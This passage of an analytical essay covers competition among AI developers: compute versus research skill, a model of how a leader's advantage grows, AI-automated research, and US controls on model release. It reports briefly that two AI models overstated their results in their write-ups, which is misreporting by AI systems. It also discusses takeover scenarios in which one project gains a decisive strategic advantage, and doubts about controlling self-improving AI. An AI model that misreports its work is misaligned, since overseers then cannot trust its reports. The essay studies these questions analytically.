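These problems matter because the chips in a training run work in step. Each processes its share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before any can continue. If a newer chip finishes its share in 10 seconds and an older one takes 15, the newer chip is idle for a third of the time. If exchanging results between distant sites adds 5 seconds, each step takes 20 seconds and the newer chip works only half the time. Answering customers' questions is much less demanding because each answer needs only a few chips. The site may therefore have been worth more to a developer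 with many customers.

SpaceX also needed the money. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The original rent would bring in $3.75 billion a quarter. A large paying customer was more attractive because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. SpaceX can also take the chips back, because from early 2027 either side may give 90 days' notice to end the deal.

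Anthropic had the opposite problem, with more customers than it had compute to serve. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company's stock market filing lists $5 billion for short-term compute in one quarter. Short-term compute costs the company more than compute under its long-term contracts.

### Meta's attempt to buy talent

Meta started from a stronger position than xAI. Its Llama 3.1 matched the best closed models for a while in 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed many users on its release in April 2025. Meta had used a special version tuned for conversation to earn the high LMSYS leaderboard rank it advertised, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and has never released it.

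Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of his staff. Newspapers reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher, and an offer worth up to $1.5 billion over six years for a start-up's co-founder, though Meta disputed that description of the second offer.

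Such pay can make sense for a company with a lot of compute. If a developer spends $20 billion a year on compute, a researcher who finds a way to get 1% more out of every chip saves it about $200 million a year. The same idea would be worth only $200,000 a year to a start-up with a compute budget of $20 million. Pay for people who know how to use compute well therefore rises as the largest compute budgets grow.

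Some people turned down Meta's money, and some recruits left within weeks, including at least two who went back to OpenAI. The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it was formed.

Muse Wonder followed in October. Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score does not cover Meta's more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, so the gap between Meta's and Anthropic's best models may be smaller. But Moonshot, which has far less compute than Meta, scored 55 on the same index with K3.1 Pro. Meta has done better with cheap models. Its Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

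### Famous founders with less compute

Two start-ups had respected researchers but much less money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former colleagues. Each start-up raised about $2 billion in 2025, before it had a product to sell. OpenAI budgeted about that much for every two weeks of compute in 2026.

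Neither start-up has led Epoch's index. Safe Superintelligence planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't judge its progress. Thinking Machines entered the market less expensively. Its first product, released in October 2025, helped customers adapt open-weight models trained by other developers. It also lost people to richer rivals. The co-founder who had turned down a reported Meta offer of up to $1.5 billion joined Meta in autumn 2025, and two others returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

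Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI, but in 2021 they could start with a first funding round of only $124 million. At that time, a small team could train a model nearly as good as the best ones for a few million dollars and use the results to attract more investment. An equally skilled team now has to raise far more before it has results to show investors.

### How much of a model's performance compute explains

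A few companies can't separate the effects of compute from those of skill very well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to do so with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, along with the compute that went into training it. Then they fitted the equation

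ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*,

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing and *c* is the training compute. The term *δ* depends on when the model came out, *ν* depends on who developed it, and *ε* is whatever remains for the individual model.

The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

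The other terms can be expressed as compute too. A developer whose *ν* is above zero gets the same result as if it had multiplied its compute by

*M* = 10^(*ν*/*β*).

Mertens and colleagues measured each major developer against a group of small ones. On this scale, *M* was 2.3 for DeepSeek, despite its reputation for cheap training, and about 61 for Microsoft, which mostly trained small models. Applying the formula to their results gives about 13 for xAI and 5 for Meta. The estimate for xAI is very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be below 1 or in the hundreds.

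Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis on only the 61 major-developer models that had used the most compute. For this subset, they estimate that Meta would have needed about 50 times as much compute as xAI to get the same score, compared with about three times as much in the full data. The two estimates differ too much to be a good guide to the size of the gap, but Meta is behind in both.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, and the developer's identity explained 14%. Nearly half remained unexplained. Two models from the same developer in the same period could differ widely. A model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

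Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, while methods that spread to the whole field over the same period had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. The extra compute alone would have raised the score from 30% to about 89%, so GPT-4.5 did slightly worse than expected for its training compute.

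Skill mattered more in small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score at least 15% fell 50-fold, with shared methods and developers' own methods contributing about equally. That fits Meta's better results with Muse Ember.

### Limits of the study

The data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming common. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added them, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The main results also come from a single test. A second test, of difficult mathematics problems, gave a similar but slightly lower share for compute at the frontier, 73% for the latest model.

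Several of the compute figures are guesses. OpenAI has never published how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, for example, so the study relies on an outside estimate. If models with guessed figures are excluded, the best model in the data is DeepSeek-V3. Compute still contributes more than any other factor to its improvement over Llama 2, but DeepSeek-V3 used only about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2.

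The study counts the compute for training each model but not for the experiments behind it, so a developer that spent billions finding a good method looks the same as one that read about the method and copied it. Some small models also owe part of their quality to larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the study's example of an efficient small model, by cutting down a bigger model and retraining it on about 94 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that retraining accounts for all the compute the study assigns to Minitron, which leaves out the compute used to train the bigger model. Microsoft, which has one of the best efficiency scores, trained many of its small models on text written by OpenAI's models.

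The data also leave out failures. Meta never released Behemoth, so it could not lower the estimate of what a large amount of compute usually achieves. A developer that releases a very large model has already shown that its engineers can train one, so the estimated effect of compute includes part of the effect of their skill.

### Whether compute or skill is the barrier

One view is that compute is the barrier to entry, and that a company with enough money can buy it. The best evidence is xAI, which started with no models or data centre and came close to the leaders within about two years by building one of the largest clusters in the world. OpenAI, which has the most compute, has also led for most of the time since GPT-4. The famous researchers who left to found start-ups with less compute have not reached the front. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to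 stay dominant unless it has better access to compute than its rivals.

On the other view, skill is the barrier, and money removes it slowly because good researchers are scarce and need time to learn to work together. Meta is the best evidence for this view. It had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate of *β*, that shortfall should reduce a score of 80% to about 79%. xAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic, which should reduce the score to about 76%. These figures are rough because they assume that each developer used the same share of its chips for training. But Meta's shortfall is far too small to explain a gap of 21 points on the Intelligence Index, even allowing for the different test. xAI's trouble with Colossus also suggests that it lacked something besides chips.

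Another possibility is that Llama 4 failed because of an unlucky design choice. If models from the same developer can differ 41-fold in efficiency, one failure is weak evidence that a company lacks skill. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for Meta's position eighteen months later, after it had changed its leaders, staff and models.

The two views can be reconciled because compute and efficiency multiply. A developer with ten times a rival's compute but a tenth of its efficiency is level with that rival. A company with enough money can add compute within months, as xAI did in Memphis. Efficiency takes longer to improve and may not improve at all, however much the company spends. Money therefore seems able to bring a newcomer close to the front, but so far it has not been enough to put one in the lead.

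Staying close to the leaders requires further spending. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, so a rival that matched it today and then kept its own spending flat would be spending only about a quarter as much after a year. Very few companies can afford to keep up, and even fewer also have the researchers to use the compute well.

The rental market also makes catching up harder, because chips tend to go to whoever can earn the most from them, and a developer that is ahead can usually earn more than one that is behind. For example, Musk built Colossus to overtake companies such as Anthropic, but Anthropic now uses it to serve its customers.

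## AI that does AI research: whether a lead can feed on itself

An AI developer can use its best model to help develop the next one, which a chip maker can't do with its best factory. Developers already have their models write code, run experiments and suggest what to try. If better models make research faster, a leader could pull further ahead even without the extra money and chips that a lead brings. Whether this happens depends on how much research AI can do and how quickly rivals catch up.

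### A simple model of a growing lead

The following model is only an illustration. Let *G* be the gap in capability between a leader and a follower. It changes at a yearly rate of

*a* + *bG* − *kG*,

where *a* is the advantage the leader has for other reasons, such as better staff, *b* is how much each unit of lead speeds up the leader's further progress, and *k* is how fast the follower copies.

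Suppose the best models gain 1.5 units a year, *a* is 0.6 and *k* is 1.2. (If a unit is ten points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 1.5 units a year is close to the recent pace.) With no feedback, *b* is zero and the gap settles at 0.5 units, or four months of progress. If *b* is 0.6, the gap settles at 1 unit, or eight months. In general, the gap settles at *a*/(*k* − *b*) if *k* is larger than *b*, and grows without limit otherwise.

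| *b* | Final gap (units) | Final lead | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 0.9 | 2 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 1.1 | 6 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1.2 or more | No limit | No limit | – |

Feedback adds little to the lead until it is nearly as strong as copying. Raising *b* from 0 to 0.6 adds four months to the lead, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 adds 32 months. But when feedback is just below the threshold, the lead takes years to reach its full size, and rivals could use that time to invest more.

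A steady lag between leaders and followers can occur with or without feedback. A lag of four months fits *b* = 0 with *k* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.6 with *k* = 1.8 equally well. Measuring *b* therefore requires evidence about research itself.

A lead can also grow through two effects that are each too weak to sustain it alone. In Sytsma's model of two rival economies, better technology encourages wider use of AI, and wider use provides experience that improves the technology. Without these effects, gaps in technology and in use would both fade. The combined lead grows if the product of the two effects exceeds the product of the two rates of fading. Suppose the technology gap would fade at a rate of 0.4 a year and the usage gap at 0.3, which gives a product of 0.12. If the effects are 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.10 and the lead fades, but raising the second effect to 0.7 brings the product to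 0.14 and the lead grows.

### The debate over decisive leads

In a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an intelligence explosion might take an AI from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations in many places. He thought projects would buy, copy and share one another's improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together and no single project would leave it behind.

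In the 2014 discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, Grace asked why intelligence should grow explosively when people can also invest money to get more money, yet investments usually grow steadily. One participant answered that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new kind of investment, and added that modern economic growth looks steady to us but would look explosive to a premodern society.

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depended on speed. In the past, leading projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that, the first project would finish before the second had begun. Even a follower that had already begun could end up far behind. Suppose each project's ability follows the curve 12/(12 − *t*), with *t* in months, and the follower is always three months behind the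 leader. When *t* is 0 for the leader, the follower has 80% of its ability. After 11 months the leader is four times as capable as the follower, and three days before the end of the twelfth month it is 31 times as capable.

Christiano replied that small groups rarely keep a powerful technology to themselves. A technology is worth more when more people use it, so its inventors usually sell it. By an estimate from the same discussion, a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A smaller gain would be enough today, because OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and a 200-fold gain on that sum would match a 10,000-fold gain on a billion dollars.

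Christiano allowed one exception. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano thought this unlikely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a project could take a decisive lead without doing more research than everyone else combined. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year, the second makes 10, and both keep theirs secret, while everyone else publishes a total of 100. Both projects can use the published discoveries, so the leader's advantage over the second grows by two discoveries a year, even though the leader makes only about a tenth of the total.

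Kokotajlo then estimated how large a lead would be decisive. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep secrets for that long because spies and careless employees would not become 10 times as effective. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take a decisive lead.

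Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. A lead measured in time shrinks automatically when progress speeds up. If a project's secrets put it a year ahead at the old pace, the same secrets put it only about five weeks ahead when progress is ten times as fast. To stay a year ahead, the project would need ten times as many secrets.

In the gap model, a tenfold speed-up of research raises frontier progress to 15 units a year and the leader's own advantage, *a*, to 6. If copying stays as slow as before and there is no feedback, the gap eventually settles at 5 units, which is still a four-month lead but ten times the difference in ability. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stays at 0.5 units, which is now only 12 days of progress. So Kokotajlo's claim about leaks still matters a great deal, even though the original argument fails.

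Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the question to countries rather than projects. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work humans can, including physical work through robots. Output could then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Larger economies would reach any given growth rate sooner. Suppose two economies that don't trade with or copy each other have 60% and 40% of world output. On the growth curve Forethought uses, by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown two and a half times, and the larger has 86% of the total.

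Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow as one bloc. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with each other. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly rise above half of world output, but considers copying the more serious objection. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, foreign factories would use it to build robots, and much of the new technology would end up outside the United States unless a determined and well-coordinated government prevented it.

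Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to use it to acquire factories and robots before a rival caught up. If it acquired $1 trillion worth and doubled that every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Forethought estimated that such equipment would at first take about a year to double, leaving the company with only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling had become more plausible, because the company would have AI well beyond the human level by then, but it still rated the scenario as unlikely.

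Copying might also become harder once AI does the research. In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that no human would then know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. This protection is still theoretical, and people still run the research at AI developers.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But people still supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't make research a quarter faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice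 as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Even that statement is hard to check. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The models have become much better since then, but that does not make people better at estimating their own speed. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

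AI models have improved rapidly on tests of particular research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared how Claude and its researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against the researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

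OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A person still has to do or repair about half of these tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

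METR reported in the same month that the best public models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also found that the models had become harder to measure, because they now match or beat skilled people on many of its tasks.

Two tests from October 2026 seem to disagree about how good AI is at research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran the experiments that the model and the experts designed. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

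Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* set models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

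The test results don't conflict if AI is already good at choosing experiments within a well-defined problem but poor at coming up with new approaches. Such AI would help a leader exploit its discoveries faster. It would also help followers, perhaps even more, since much of what they do is get known methods to work.

The overall pace of AI progress doesn't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was long before AI could do much research, and it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of trial-and-error training.

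A better test is whether the developer with the best research tools pulled ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that in late 2025 and early 2026 most insiders thought Anthropic was ahead in the areas that mattered, especially in coding agents, the main tool for speeding up AI research. If feedback were already strong, that lead should have grown during 2026. But by autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. The evidence from practical work is less clear. In results that Anthropic published in November, Fable 5.2 completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also had stronger models that it did not sell to the public.

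### Compute as a brake

Research needs experiments as well as ideas and code, and experiments need chips. If AI makes every researcher ten times as fast but the developer has the same number of chips, a training run that took a month still takes a month, and the researchers spend more time waiting.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about code. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on other work, such as interpreting results, and needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would get only twice as much research done. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that each of its engineers was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If Kwa's model were right, most of that extra code could not be speeding up research. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the model.

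Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly a 40-fold gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, is very sceptical of that estimate and thinks about fivefold would be enough.

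If the supply of chips is fixed and progress is proportional to *L*^*α*, where *L* is how fast the staff work, Anthropic's estimate implies that *α* is about 0.19, and Redwood Research's implies about 0.43. If staff really worked four times as fast, progress would be about 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% faster on Redwood's.

These numbers allow a rough guess at *b*. The follower must be assumed to use AI too, because AI that speeds up everyone's research equally doesn't widen the lead. Suppose the leader is one unit, or eight months, ahead. Its AI makes its research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while the follower's older AI makes the follower's research 1.3 times as fast. The leader's better models then give it a research speed advantage of about 38%. If the frontier advances 1.5 units a year, *b* is about 0.6. With multipliers of 1.3 and 1.1, *b* is below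 0.3. To reach the threshold of 1.2, the leader would have to be 80% faster than a follower only eight months behind. The follower's multipliers are guesses, but Anthropic says AI has less than doubled its research speed, so such a large advantage over rivals is unlikely for now. If Claude's share of the work keeps rising as fast as it did during 2026, this could change within a year or two.

AI could also reduce the number of chips needed for research. If a model chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert, a developer can learn as much from fewer than half the chips. But running the model also takes chips. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the chips that ran it were not available for experiments or customers.

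A shortage of chips can both hold the leader back and protect it. In Sytsma's model, limited hardware slows the spread of the leader's AI at first. But if the leader earns more and spends the income on hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage becomes a barrier for the follower. Anthropic's use of the data centre that xAI built to compete with it is a small example. Sytsma also found that a follower gets much better results by responding while the gap is small. Later responses helped much less, even when the follower spent more, and helped least against an AI that was improving itself.

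The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's most extreme forecast, AI fully takes over its own improvement and only compute limits how fast it progresses. Anthropic is unsure whether people could control such a system, and would like the world to have a way to slow or pause development. A pause would have to cover followers too, or they would use it to close the gap.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Of recent models, Claude Mythos Preview came closest to giving its developer a large lead that it kept to itself. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack software. Selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

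Mythos was well ahead of the trend. METR found that it could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could then measure. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a jump of that size in the model's general ability.

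That analysis also gives two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic calculated the general score itself and may have tuned the model more closely to its own tests than to Epoch's. Second, leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models. If size explains the jump, Anthropic got ahead by using more compute on one model, which rivals could also do. The pace would then slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. In the gap model, that would be a temporary rise in *a* and would provide little evidence about *b*.

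OpenAI caught up quickly in general ability. By early June it had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within about a point of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic sold to everyone. If it is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted two months at most. But OpenAI is unlikely to have trained such a model from scratch in that time. It was probably already developing its own, so its speed is poor evidence about copying.

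Moonshot, which had less compute, took about six and a half months to reach a similar level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as measured by a different index. In British and American government tests, the earlier Kimi K3 was much further behind the best models in hacking, the skill Anthropic had tried hardest to restrict. But Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

### US controls on model release

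That summer, the US government began to influence when developers could sell their best models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

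The order states that it does not require a licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how it treats different developers.

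A forced withdrawal costs the leader sales, but it also stops imitators from collecting the model's answers. In this case both effects lasted only 19 days. A review before release may do more to extend a lead, because the developer can use the finished model in its own research while followers wait to see it. A 30-day review puts anyone who learns mainly from the developer's released models another month behind. Controls could instead shorten a lead if they applied mainly to the strongest developer and let the second strongest catch up.

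### What withholding a model gains and costs

Withholding a model prevents distillation, because outsiders can't train on answers they never see. It does less to prevent other kinds of imitation. Rivals learned from Mythos Preview that a jump of that size was possible, just as they had learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reasoning models were worth building.

The Mythos case doesn't clearly show whether withholding a model slows followers, because Anthropic began selling a similar one, Fable 5, after two months. Fable 5 had been on sale for most of the four months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model. If those include most requests about hacking, imitators would learn less from Fable 5 about hacking than about programming, which would fit the larger gap in hacking skill.

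Anthropic seems to have been able to afford withholding its best model. Its annualised revenue (a month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $47 billion in May, when Mythos Preview was still restricted, and $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026). The same article reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper ones thrived. If a top model would bring in 10% of sales at the July level (an invented share), withholding it would cost about $540 million a month. The real loss would be smaller while compute was scarce, because Anthropic could use the same chips to serve customers of its other models. It would be larger if business customers moved to an equally good product from a rival.

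A developer that withheld everything would have to rely on its investors' money. In 2019, Kokotajlo thought a leading project could do this for about five years while keeping its discoveries secret, and cited DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Without sales, it would need about $40 billion a year from investors just to keep its compute at that level, while its rivals kept earning money and buying more chips.

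The gap model shows how lost income could cancel the benefit of secrecy. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.6, and secrecy cuts the speed of copying from 1.2 to 0.9. The leader's lead then grows from eight months to 16. But if the lost income forces the leader to give up enough chips to halve *a*, the lead goes back to eight months. A developer would do better to keep its research methods and its best model private for a while and sell its other models, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
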